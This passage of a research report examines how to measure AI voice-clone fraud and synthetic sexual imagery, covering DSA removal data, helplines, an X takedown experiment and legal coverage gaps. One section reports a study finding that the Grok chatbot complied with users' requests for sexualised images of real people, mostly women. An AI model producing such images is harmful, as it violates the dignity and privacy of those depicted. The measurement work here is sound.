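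Press releases are easier to search than court files, but prosecutors choose which cases to publicise, and they have reason to favour ones that involve AI. A better count would start with all the fraud, identity-theft and money-laundering cases in a few courts. Researchers would search the charging documents and plea agreements for words such as "AI-generated" and "cloned", then read a random sample of the remaining files to estimate how many AI cases the search had missed.

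Suppose the search found 40 cases among 5,000 files, and a sample of 500 from the other 4,960 turned up two more. That would imply about 20 missed cases and a total of about 60. But with only two cases in the sample, the number missed could range from two to about 70. The estimate would also leave out cases where nobody recorded how the caller produced the voice.

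## Platform removal data and direct counts of abusive material

Police and court records do not include websites' removals of fake images, so measuring removals requires data from platforms, regulators and helplines. Researchers can also count the images on the sites directly, which does not depend on victims reporting them.

### What the removal records contain

The largest public source is a database run by the European Commission. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to file a "statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict a user's content. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) describes how the Commission has collected these statements since September 2023, at first from the largest platforms and since February 2024 from others as well. Companies must also publish reports showing how many removals and appeals they handled and how quickly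 they acted.

The European Commission's filing instructions, *API and Schema*, include a category for "cyber violence against women". Platforms can add a keyword for intimate material shared without consent and another for deepfakes that use a real person's features. They must also state the content type, and "synthetic media" is one of the options. In principle, anyone could use these fields to count the synthetic sexual images that platforms removed in the EU.

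In practice the count would be unreliable, because the keywords are optional. A platform can file a fake nude under its own rules on nudity and never mention that it was a deepfake, so a zero may mean that nobody filled in the field. The categories have also changed: an older list, reproduced by the trading platform eToro (2025), has a category for "non-consensual behaviour" that the current list lacks. A graph that ignored the change could show intimate-image removals disappearing from one category and appearing in another.

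Totals for the whole database are not useful for this purpose. Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of statements a month about product listings, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that summarises the data. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight large platforms, but they studied automation and differences between countries, not intimate images.

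The database also leaves out much of the data needed to measure enforcement. Platforms file a statement when they restrict something, so victims' requests that they refuse or ignore do not appear. The European Commission's sample record has the date of the content and the date of the decision, but no date for the complaint, so analysts can work out how long an image was online but not how long the victim waited. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, only services that spread users' content to the public have to file, so cloud storage and web hosting are outside the database, even if they hold the same pictures.

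Another source is StopNCII, a free tool for people who fear that someone will share an intimate image of them. On the user's own device, the software turns the image into a fingerprint, a short code from which nobody can rebuild the picture. Participating platforms receive the code and can block uploads that match it. The two million images reported in UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) are ones that people wanted to protect, and many may never have been posted. The tool also needs a copy of the image, so someone who has only heard about a fake cannot register it.

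SWGfL, the British charity behind StopNCII, also runs a helpline whose staff ask websites to take images down. SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* records 24,786 reports to the helpline, up 11% in a year, and 20,841 images that staff reported for removal, up 34%. Websites removed 94% of those images, which leaves about 1,250 online. Women appeared in 98.9% of the images, and staff reported an average of 10.9 images per woman. If that average covers every woman the helpline helped, it helped only about 1,900 women. The apparent size of the year's work therefore depends on whether one counts reports, images or women.

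The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for child sexual abuse imagery, deals with this problem by keeping separate datasets for reports, web addresses, images, videos, children and digital fingerprints, as set out in its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. Statistics on adult victims would benefit from the same separation, especially since one web address can hold a whole album.

### The 48-hour duty since May 2026

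When the American removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make one. The week before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had sent letters reminding 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline.

The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites that month. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to 12 Nudify AI Websites* (2026) reports that the sites appeared to break the law by offering victims no clear removal process. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. The letters seem poorly suited to these sites, because a site that sends a fake nude only to the person who ordered it may have nothing public to remove. Such a site could perhaps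 satisfy the FTC by adding a request form and keep making fakes.

By early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have published the number of complaints it had received or announced a case against any platform for breaking the removal duty. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), from September, explains how victims can complain but gives no figures. In the nearest case, announced in October, the FTC (2026) alleges that a company deceived sextortion victims by promising to identify the criminals and stop the attacks. The case does not involve a platform's failure to remove images.

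Six months is a short time for a regulator to investigate and sue, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that platforms are complying or that the FTC is not trying. The number of complaints would be more informative, though it would not include victims who never found the image or did not know that the FTC takes complaints.

Ferguson's letters asked platforms to give each removal request an identifying number and to tell the person who made it what they decided and why, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. The numbers would make compliance with the duty much easier to measure, because the FTC could follow a group of requests from start to finish, as criminologists follow a cohort of recorded crimes. But the Act does not mention numbers, so platforms may be free to ignore this part of the letters.

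### Why a count of removals says little

Suppose one platform reports removing 900 synthetic sexual images last year and another reports removing 450. The first seems to be working twice as hard. The table adds invented figures for other measures that platforms rarely publish.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that users posted | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid removal requests | 1,000 | 500 |
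| Fakes removed | 900 | 450 |
| Of these, removed within 48 hours | 300 | 430 |
| Of these, back online within a month | 450 | 45 |
| Lawful images removed by mistake | 100 | 200 |

Both platforms removed 90% of the fakes that victims asked them to remove, but Platform A met the 48-hour limit for 30% of requests, compared with 86% for Platform B. Half of the fakes Platform A removed came back. A month later, 450 of the 20,000 fakes on Platform A (about 2%) were gone, compared with 405 of 1,000 (about 41%) on Platform B.

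Platform B makes mistakes because it removes images quickly. Of the 650 images it took down, 200 were lawful, such as pictures that adult performers had posted of themselves. A regulator that looked only at removals would count those 200 as successes. A platform can also improve its removal rate by rejecting more requests as invalid, because the rate's denominator excludes rejected requests.

Nobody outside a platform can fill in most of this table. A platform knows how many removal requests it received and when it acted, but it knows only about the fakes it has found. Estimating the total number posted requires a random sample of posts.

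### Time to removal when some images stay up

Average removal time is a misleading statistic if it leaves out the images that nobody has removed. Survival analysis, which can allow for unfinished criminal cases, can do the same for these images. Its Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share still online after each removal:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d / n) over all removals up to time t

n is the number of images that researchers were still following just before a removal, and d is the number removed at that moment. An image that researchers stop following counts in n only until then. The table shows ten invented requests.

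| Hours after the request | What happened | Images followed until then | Estimated share still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Removed | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | Removed | 9 | 80% |
| 24 | Researchers stopped checking | 8 | 80% |
| 30 | Removed | 7 | 69% |
| 50 | Removed | 6 | 57% |
| 72 | Researchers stopped checking | 5 | 57% |
| 100 | Removed | 4 | 43% |
| 504 (21 days) | Three still online at the end | 3 | 43% |

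The platform could accurately report an average removal time of 42 hours, with 60% of removals made within the 48-hour limit, but both figures leave out the images that stayed up. By the Kaplan–Meier estimate, only 31% of the images were gone after 48 hours, and the median removal time was 100 hours. Over the first 21 days, the average image was online for about 242 hours, nearly six times the platform's 42-hour average.

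The method assumes that images researchers lose track of are removed at the same rate as the rest. That would be wrong if, say, victims stopped checking because they had given up on a platform that never answered. Analysts also need to know who removed each image. If the person who posted it deleted it after an angry phone call, counting the deletion as a platform removal would overstate the platform's enforcement.

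### Fifty fake nudes on X

Researchers can work around the missing data by posting images themselves and timing the platform's response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, before US law required platforms to remove such images. They used AI to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial recognition and image searches that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, for a total of 50 posts.

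The researchers then reported the posts in the names of the invented women. For five accounts they used X's form for non-consensual nudity, and for the other five they claimed copyright infringement. American copyright law requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice, while the nudity rule was only X's policy. The two reports were worded similarly, but the copyright version had to be longer because X rejected a short one in a trial run.

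X removed all 25 images that the researchers reported for copyright infringement, taking 20 hours on average and at most 25 hours. It removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity during the three-week study. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and took no action against those in the nudity group. The survival curve for the copyright group falls to zero within about a day, while the curve for the nudity group stays at 100% for all 21 days, so the average removal time for that group is known only to exceed three weeks.

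If the 25 nudity reports were independent, the true removal rate could still be as high as about 11%, even though X removed none of the images. But X removed all the copyright images of the same woman within minutes of each other, so it may have treated each woman's reports as one case. With only five independent cases, the true rate could be as high as 45%. The difference between the two reporting routes is much harder to explain by chance. If chance had decided which five of the ten accounts lost their images, all five would be the accounts reported for copyright only once in 252 tries.

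Other features of the test may have made X less responsive than it would be to a real victim. Unlike its copyright form, X's nudity form requires official identification. An invented woman cannot have genuine identification, which may have given X a reason to ignore the reports. The posts came from new accounts and got about eight views each, so they were not urgent. X also allows consensual adult content, and pictures tagged "#porn" are normally consensual.

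Copyright is still a poor remedy for most victims. The copyright in a photograph belongs to the person who took it, so a woman can usually claim it only for her selfies. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, who may be the man she is trying to get away from. Li and several of the same colleagues argue more broadly in *A Law of One's Own* (2024) that copyright law is ineffective for intimate images.

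In a pilot study, Li and colleagues posted the same picture twice and reported one copy. X left the other online, even when the same account had posted both. They also note that fingerprinting systems such as StopNCII can miss edited copies. The new American removal duty covers known identical copies but not edited ones. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Li welcomes the legal pressure but worries that fast removals will take down other content too. Li also points out that victims must still search for the images and start again when they reappear on another site.

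The helpline's 94% and X's 0% are probably both accurate because they measure different things. Helpline staff deal with many websites and know which ones respond and whom to contact. The Michigan researchers used one company's public form, as a victim acting alone would.

Repeating the test under the new duty would be difficult because nobody can honestly sign the required statement of non-consent for an invented woman, or for a volunteer who has agreed to take part. A better design would follow real requests, with helplines recording when they sent each one and checking the reported web address every few hours.

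### Counting fakes that Grok made in public

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users publicly on X and can edit pictures they post, so researchers can see the user, the request and the resulting image. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, used these public exchanges to measure how often Grok made sexualised images of real people on request.

The researchers asked X for data under the EU law that gives researchers access, but X refused. They then set up ten accounts that visited Grok's page of replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, saving about 20 of the latest conversations each time. This produced 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 included an image made by Grok. The images were no longer available for 1,436 of these.

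An AI model, Qwen3.5, examined the other 50,041 conversations and flagged 2,643 as cases where Grok had complied with a user's request for such an image. One researcher then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. The rate is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

The true rate is probably higher than either figure. To check the model, three researchers labelled 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not. The model had found about 98% of the cases they identified, and Fontana and colleagues conclude that it probably missed few. However, this sample overstates the share of cases the model finds, because it includes only 100 of the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full data. One missed case among those 100 would produce a score of 98%. If 1% of all the unflagged conversations were abusive,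 the model missed about 470 cases, nearly a quarter of the total.

| Assumption | Abusive conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users who claimed to be the person depicted consented | 1,469 of 50,041 | 2.9% |
| All confirmed cases were abusive, and the model missed none | 1,526 of 50,041 | 3.0% |
| 1% of unflagged conversations were abusive too | 2,000 of 50,041 | 4.0% |
| The model missed none, but every vanished picture was abusive | 2,962 of 51,477 | 5.8% |

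The last row is an upper limit on the effect of the missing pictures. Users or X probably deleted some of them for being abusive, but surely not all. Labelling a sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would do more to narrow the range, though the researchers had good reason to limit how much of this material people had to see.

The sampling could also bias the result slightly. Each visit collected about 20 conversations however busy Grok was, so conversations at quiet times were more likely to be selected. If abusive requests are more common at those times, such as late at night, the estimated rate is a little too high.

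In January 2026, before the study began, X limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers and added filters against putting real people in revealing clothes. The 3% is therefore the rate after those restrictions. Nobody collected comparable data beforehand, so it cannot show whether the restrictions worked. The study also doesn't provide a total, because the researchers don't know how many images Grok makes, and it excludes private use of Grok.

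The definition of abuse is wider than those in most criminal laws. Requests to remove clothing or increase nudity appeared in 42% of the cases, but others involved requests for a bunny suit, a see-through dress or a different pose. The American offence covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of these 1,526 images would probably fall outside it.

Direct observation also shows who makes the images and whom they depict, without relying on self-reports. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of them made 20% of the requests, so suspending a few accounts would have an unusually large effect. About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. Private individuals made up 23%, but that share is uncertain because the model assigned people to the right public role only 52% of the time.

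### Deepfake sites, downloads and nudify traffic

Other researchers have counted material on sites that specialise in it. MrDeepFakes, once the largest site for deepfake pornography, hosted 43,000 videos with 1.5 billion views in November 2023, according to a study summarised in Indicator's *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*. Most videos named the person depicted, so the researchers could identify 3,803 people. This figure is unusually useful because it counts victims rather than files. The site's rules allowed only famous targets, but 271 of the 1,942 people who appeared most often were not celebrities.

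Some counts measure the tools for making abusive images rather than the images themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, most of them on the site Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models that the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women. Download counts don't measure how many abusive images were made, because a person who downloads a model may make thousands of images or none, and some will make images that are not sexual.

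Researchers can use forums to compare activity over time. According to Fontana and colleagues, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) followed three forums where people make deepfake pornography and found that the new American law did not reduce activity. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied the message board 4chan, where some users ask for fakes and others make them. Such posts are direct evidence of demand, including demand for images of people who will never learn about them.

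Nudification sites are harder to observe because they show each image only to the customer, so researchers have estimated their traffic instead. The analysis company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, estimated that 85 sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. The lower figure may not mean that traffic fell, because the two teams followed different sites and may have counted visitors differently.

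The choice of which sites to track can by itself create a trend in measured traffic. Operators change addresses when a host or search engine drops them, or when prosecutors seize a domain. A fixed list of sites will show traffic falling even if customers have only moved to new addresses, while a list that keeps adding newly discovered sites will tend to show it rising. Matching sites by operator, for example through shared payment accounts or code, would avoid some of this distortion.

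Traffic also does not measure the number of victims. If one visit in 20 produced a fake nude of a real person, 18.5 million monthly visits would mean 925,000 images a month. If only one in 500 did, because most visitors were curious or would not pay, there would be 37,000. The operators' records would show how many images were made, and courts could order their disclosure if a regulator or a victim sued.

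### Incident databases and the news

Several organisations keep databases of harm caused by AI, and writers often use the number of entries to measure how fast harm is growing. Most entries come from news reports. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Deepfake Pornography Sparks Digital Sex Crime Crisis in South Korea*, covers the whole national problem, although South Korean police recorded 1,827 deepfake offences in a single year. The entry is based on an article about a team in Seoul that removes the images. The entry's summary and its explanation for calling this an incident are both labelled "AI generated".

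Journalists choose stories because they are new, large or strange, or because the victim is famous. Newspapers around the world covered the Hong Kong worker who paid out $25.6 million, but few would cover a pensioner who lost £800 to a cloned voice. Average losses in a news-based database are therefore far higher than in a victim survey. Cases that reach court are also over-represented, since reporters can quote the charges safely.

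Changes over time are even less reliable, because a crime becomes less newsworthy as it becomes more common. Suppose reporters cover 5% of 1,000 cases in one year, when the crime is new, and 0.5% of 5,000 cases three years later. Entries in the database would fall from 50 to 25 even though the crime had grown fivefold. Entries can also rise while the crime declines, if a scandal leads editors to look for similar stories.

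These databases are still useful for finding cases. A researcher studying how offenders use cloned voices can start from the entries and then look up the court files. The databases are poorly suited to capture–recapture, because reporters get many of their stories from the police, so the entries would overlap too much with police records.

### Scam advertisements and cloned voices

Limited removal data exist for fraud. The EU database has a category for scams and fraud, with further keywords for phishing and impersonation, and a platform can mark the content as synthetic media. A fake video of a politician recommending an investment could appear under all of these labels. The optional fields cause the same problem as for intimate images, and the number of advertisements removed does not show how many people saw them before removal.

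Researchers can count advertisements directly because EU law requires the largest platforms to keep searchable archives of them. They could follow the Grok study by drawing a random sample, using software to flag advertisements with a famous face or voice, and having people check the results. They could then weight each advertisement by how many users saw it. In the United States, the FTC asked in September 2026 for public comments on whether its rule against impersonating businesses and government should address how platforms optimise advertisements, according to an announcement listed by Newsroom America.

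Nothing comparable seems to exist for cloned-voice calls, which are private and which phone companies do not monitor. Researchers can study ordinary scam calls by connecting unused phone numbers and recording the incoming calls. A team at North Carolina State University did this with more than 66,000 lines for eleven months. But a caller who imitates a daughter's voice needs her mother's number, so an unused line would almost never receive such a call.

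Banks are better placed, because many record their customers' calls. They could run software that detects synthetic speech on recordings from accounts where a fraud later came to light, and have investigators listen to the calls it flags. This would measure how often criminals use cloned voices to get past a bank's security, but it would miss scam calls to parents and grandparents. The companies that sell voice cloning probably hold the best evidence on those calls, since they know which voices their customers copied and what speech they generated. Investigators with a victim's name and the date of the call could ask these companies to search for a match.

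## Telling a missing law from an unenforced one

When a fake nude stays online or a fraudster keeps the money, either no law applied or nobody enforced the one that did. Most counts of reports, charges and removals look the same in both situations. The difference matters because creating a new offence does little if nobody reads victims' reports, and hiring more detectives does little if the conduct isn't a crime. Researchers can tell the two apart only by examining individual cases, including ones that never reached the police.

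### Coding cases one at a time

1. Define the harm by what people did. For synthetic imagery, this means making, requesting, sharing, threatening to share, keeping or watching a fake. For fraud, it means using a cloned voice or face to get money.
2. Draw the sample from victim surveys and helplines. Where possible, add people whom investigators identify from seized devices, because many of them will not know about the images.
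3. Record the facts of each case, including the dates, the countries involved, where the image or money went, and what the victim wanted.
4. Ask two lawyers to decide separately whether any offence or duty covered the conduct in that place on that date. Don't tell them how the case ended, because a lawyer who knows that the police did nothing may conclude that no law applied.
5. For the cases that the law covers, find the step at which each one stopped.
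6. Count the cases at each stopping point and choose the remedy that fits.

Police files are the wrong place to start because officers record only conduct they believe is an offence, so a sample of recorded crimes would almost entirely miss harms that no law covers. The roughly 80 women in the Minnesota case would not appear in it. Surveys and helplines have their own biases. Helpline callers know about the image and want help, while survey respondents may have forgotten the details, so analysts should report the two groups separately.

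The lawyers will sometimes disagree. Suppose they code 200 cases, and both find that the law covers 130 and that it does not cover 40. They split on the other 30, with one lawyer finding coverage in 10 and the other in 20. The coverage gap is then between 20% and 35% of cases. Analysts can measure the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

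The two lawyers agree in 85% of cases and would agree in 60% by chance, so kappa is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. Much lower values are common when the categories are vague. When two researchers on Umbach's team sorted free-text comments about deepfakes into four themes, kappa was between 0.135 and 0.225.

| Where the case stopped | What the evidence would look like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No law applied | Neither lawyer finds an offence or duty that fits | New offence or duty |
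| Recognition | The victim learned of it only from police or a third party | Police or platforms tell victims |
| Report | The victim knew and wanted action, but told no official body | Better reporting channel |
| Investigation | Police closed the case without following available leads | More or better-trained investigators |
| Identification, with evidence abroad | A foreign platform or bank did not answer | Foreign cooperation |
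| Removal or refund | A platform or bank refused a valid request | Stronger duty, or enforcement of the existing one |

Some cases fit none of these rows because the victim did not want an official response. *'Young People Just Resolve It in Their Own Group'*, a study of young people's views on the sharing of intimate images, suggests that criminal law will offer only some victims the help they seek. Coders should set these cases aside only if the victim knew what the police or a platform could have done.

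Recording only the step where a case stopped can also exaggerate how much one remedy would achieve. *The Enforcement of Intimate Image Offences and the Effectiveness of Victim Services*, a study in Taiwan, links poor coordination to complex rules, divided jurisdiction and images scattered across many platforms. A victim there might overcome one obstacle and meet the next. Coders should therefore note every step that would probably have failed, even if the case never reached it.

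### Voice-clone fraud

Fraud law does not depend on the method, so lawyers would find that an offence covers nearly every case in which a caller used a cloned voice to ask for money. The enforcement gap should therefore appear mainly at recognition and identification, because victims seldom know whether the voice was synthetic and a caller can fake the phone number. Deborah Del Mastro recognised the fraud and the police opened an investigation, but the money went to Mexico. On the facts known so far, the remedies would be tracing the payment and getting help from Mexican authorities, and a new offence of voice cloning would not help her.

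The coding should treat the crime and the refund separately. If no rule required the bank to repay a customer who sent the money herself, the law on compensation has a coverage gap, even if the criminal law fully covers the caller's serious offence.

Rules on automated calls also cover some voice-clone calls. According to the New York State Bar Association, US regulators can fine illegal robocallers and block calls from the phone companies that carry their calls, and the people who receive the calls can sue. These measures are more useful against a campaign that sends the same synthetic message to thousands of phones than against a person who calls one mother and speaks through voice-changing software.

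Pennsylvania has nevertheless created a separate offence. A law signed in July 2025 makes it a crime to create or share a deepfake with intent to defraud or injure (Crowell & Moring, *Forged Faces, Real Liability*, 2025). It may apply earlier than ordinary fraud law, for example when someone has cloned a voice but not yet made a call. It would more certainly help with measurement, because convictions under it would be recorded as deepfake cases. However, prosecutors would have to prove that the voice was fake, so they may prefer the older offences.

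### Synthetic sexual imagery

For imagery, the answer depends heavily on where and when the offender acted. The table shows which acts are criminal when the fake depicts an adult who has not consented.

| Act | England and Wales, 2025 | England and Wales, since 6 February 2026 | US federal law, since 19 May 2025 | South Korea, since 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a fake and keeping it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
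| Sharing a fake online | Yes | Yes | Yes, with conditions | Yes |
| Watching a fake | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a survey in England finds 200 victims, and in 80 cases the offender made a fake but never shared it. The coverage gap is 40% under the law in force in 2025 and zero under the current law. But if victims report a fifth of those 80 cases and police bring charges in 2.5% of the reported cases, about the West Midlands rate for sharing offences, the new offence would add an expected 0.4 charges. It would close the coverage gap but leave the enforcement gap almost unchanged.

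An offence that seems to apply can also have gaps. Some American states punish the sharing of an intimate image only if the offender intended to harm the victim. *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You* argues that the constitutional protection of free speech does not require this condition. The intent requirement could exclude many offenders, since most people who admitted sharing AI-generated sexual images in the three-country survey were not trying to destroy the target's reputation. In *Revenge Porn*, Fallik, Stone and colleagues compared state statutes with research on the offence and found that much of the legislation does not match how people commit it.

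To tell a missing law from an unenforced one, researchers have to read the statutes, because counts of states with a law can disagree and don't show whom the laws target. *Revenge Porn and AI Generated Porn Laws* (2026) calls Iowa the 35th state to criminalise nonconsensual pornography, in March 2024, when other sources counted 48. The lower figure may include only states with a separate offence, or it may come from an out-of-date list. For synthetic images, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) coded 63 laws in 44 states and found that most target the people who make, request or share the images. Only five (7.9%) explicitly target the companies behind the technology.

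Minnesota's 2026 law applies to the operators of nudification tools, so it would not have made the man who created the images in the Minnesota case a criminal. Lawyers coding a sample from Minnesota should therefore use separate codes for the person and the tool.

### How a survey can hide a coverage gap

A survey can miss a coverage gap if its questions are based on existing law. When ONS redesigned its questions on sexual offences, it reviewed the legislation to decide what to ask about. Sharing a sexual deepfake was in scope because it was already an offence, but ONS left out creating one because no specific law then prohibited it.

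This rule was reasonable for a survey that exists to estimate crime, but a designer who applies it consistently will never find harm outside the law. A woman whose former partner made a fake nude of her and showed it only to her would have had nothing to report in the survey. If researchers compared the survey with police records, they would find no unrecorded cases of this kind and might conclude that the problem was rare.

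The omission also makes it harder to evaluate the new offence. Parliament passed it in June 2025, after ONS had finished testing, and that November ONS said only that it would consider adding a question. Even if it adds one soon, there will be no earlier answers for comparison. A question about events since the age of 16 could recover some of the history, but respondents would have to say when each fake was made, and many never knew.

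Voyeurism, by contrast, was already illegal, and ONS left it out because victims are often unaware of it. A victim survey can omit an act because it is lawful or because victims don't know about it. ONS left out making a fake because it was lawful, although victims are often unaware of that too. To avoid omitting lawful acts, designers can ask what happened and leave the legal classification to analysts, who can update it when the law changes.

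### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Umbach and colleagues treat the high victimization rates in South Korea and Australia, which had relevant laws, as evidence that laws are not enough to deter offenders. Seven of the ten countries they surveyed had no legal protection.

These rates do not show that the laws failed. Legislators may act first where the abuse is most common, so high rates may lead to laws. The survey also counted all incidents since age 18, including fakes made before the law existed. If deepfake video had been available for five and a half years and 0.6% of adults became victims each year, the total would be 3.3%. A law that halved the yearly rate for the last three years would lower the total to 2.4%, so it would seem to have cut offending by only about a quarter. Even that comparison requires knowing what the total would have been without the law.

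People also have to know about a law before it can deter them, as Umbach and colleagues point out. They add that few offenders had faced prosecution. In South Korea, 31.1% of respondents had never heard of deepfake pornography before the survey, and only 3.0% were quite familiar with it. The high rates there are therefore weak evidence about what a well-known and well-enforced law would do.

Claims that laws have worked often have the same weakness. The 19th (2024) quotes a victims' lawyer, Goldberg, who credits the spread of state laws over ten years with "a tremendous reduction in revenge porn". Goldberg may be right, but the article doesn't compare those states with places that had no law. Goldberg also says that deepfakes have taken its place, so some offenders may have changed their method instead of stopping.

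A better comparison uses places that did not change their law in the same period. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in places with the new law) − (change in places without it)

If the share of adults who were victims rose from 1.0% in the year before a law to 1.6% in the year after in states that passed it, and from 1.0% to 2.2% in other states, the estimated effect of the law is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 percentage points. The law would have prevented half of the expected increase, even though victimization rose. The rates have to come from a survey, because a new offence raises police counts even if behaviour stays the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, researchers would need about 12,000 respondents in each group in each year, or roughly 50,000 interviews in total.

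The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the trends matched in the years before the law.

### What happened on three forums

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* is the most careful attempt yet to measure the effect of an American deepfake law. On 28 April 2025, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A week later the largest deepfake site, MrDeepFakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. For the paper, Cuevas and Ribeiro counted weekly posts on 4chan and two unnamed sites from November 2024 to September 2025.

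The comparison for each site was a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of its other pornography sections that closely matched activity in the deepfake section before the House vote. The estimated effect is the difference in activity between the deepfake section and this mixture after the vote.

| Section | Extra posts per week, compared with the control |
|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 |
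| Site A, deepfakes | 737 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 |
| Site B, fakes | 17 (not significant) |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 (not significant) |

On 4chan, 86.1% of a random sample of 1,000 opening posts were requests for fakes. To test whether the gaps could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis, treating each of the other sections as the law's target. On site A, the deepfake section departed furthest from its control among 27 sections, which would happen by chance about one time in 27. 4chan had only ten sections to compare, so even the largest gap there would occur by chance one time in ten.

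Posting clearly did not collapse, but the study cannot isolate the law's effect. When MrDeepFakes closed, its users may have moved to the three forums, raising posts there even if the total across all sites fell. The increase on site A began in mid-March, before the House vote and around a British compliance deadline. Cuevas and Ribeiro acknowledge both problems, although some of their summaries attribute the increase to the Act alone. Better AI tools may also have increased posting in the deepfake sections without affecting other kinds of pornography, and the control cannot correct for that.

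The data end in September 2025, four months after the criminal provisions took effect and well before platforms had to remove images. The researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking material down. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of announcing a law than about the effects of enforcing it.

### Using the states that acted at different times

American states have passed laws on many subjects in different years, so researchers can compare early adopters with states that had not yet acted. *Disrupting Violence, Protecting Lives* (de Assis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to laws that made non-fatal strangulation a specific offence. It links the date of each state's law to FBI homicide records from 1990 to 2019 to estimate the law's effect on killings by intimate partners.

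Measuring homicides avoids a serious problem with how police record strangulation. Before these laws, police often recorded it as simple assault or not at all, so a rise in recorded strangulations would mostly have reflected better classification. A strangulation law has much less effect on whether police record a killing. The researchers also looked at killings by strangers, which the laws should not have affected. If those had changed at the same time, something other than the laws would probably have been responsible.

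When states adopt a law at different times, a simple analysis may compare later adopters with states that already have the law. If the effect in the early states is still growing, the later laws will look less effective than they are. de Assis and colleagues use a two-stage method. It first estimates the ordinary differences between states and years from places and periods without the law, then measures how far places and periods with the law depart from that baseline.

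Rees (2020) reports a similar analysis of state laws against bullying, with bullying victimization among the outcomes. The laws reduced bullying, depression and suicidal thoughts among teenagers, and were associated with a 13–16% fall in suicides among girls aged 14 to 18. A similar study of laws on synthetic sexual imagery would need a measure of victimization that does not depend on the police, such as a yearly survey question with the same wording in every state.

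No published study appears to apply this design to intimate-image or deepfake laws, and doing so is getting harder. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 42 new state laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by 10 July of that year. By 9 January 2026, 46 states had such a law, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. Only a few states without one remain for comparison, and the federal law has applied in all of them since May 2025. Some of the 46 states have laws that cover only images of children, so those states could still serve as a comparison for laws about adults.

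Offenders can also act over the internet from outside the victim's state, where its law may not deter them. This would make the law's estimated effect too small. The problem may be modest for fakes of people the offender knows, who often live nearby, and severe for fakes of celebrities, so researchers should analyse the two separately.

Minnesota's nudification law had been in force for about nine weeks when a federal appeals court put it on hold on 2 October 2026. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI's chatbot had already changed because of the law. Researchers could test the law's effect by comparing visits to nudification services from Minnesota and from neighbouring states before, during and after those nine weeks. A fall in August followed by a rebound in October would be hard to explain by a general trend. Visitors who hide their location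 with a VPN would make the comparison less accurate, and nine weeks may be too short for smaller sites to react.

### Is existing law enough?

Some people argue that existing law is adequate because it punishes the harm whatever tool the offender uses. The argument is strong for voice-clone fraud, and it has some force for imagery because prosecutors can use laws on harassment, stalking and extortion. In Iowa, a man accused over the sharing of a woman's intimate photo settled her civil claim but still faced criminal harassment charges, according to *Revenge Porn and AI Generated Porn Laws*. The Mercatus Center's *The Deepfake Challenge* argues that older law already protects people in some states but makes redress difficult in many others. It favours narrow changes and warns that technically impossible mandates create only an illusion of safety.

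A large share of cases that no existing offence covers would be evidence against this position. The Minnesota women are one example, but nobody has coded a representative sample. Uneven punishment would also count against it. Brookings' *Closing the sextortion sentencing gap*, which predates the current AI tools, found that prosecutors had many charges to choose from but that sentences bore little relation to the number of victims or the gravity of the crime. Brookings attributed this to the lack of a specific federal offence. A new offence can therefore be worthwhile even where existing law covers the conduct.

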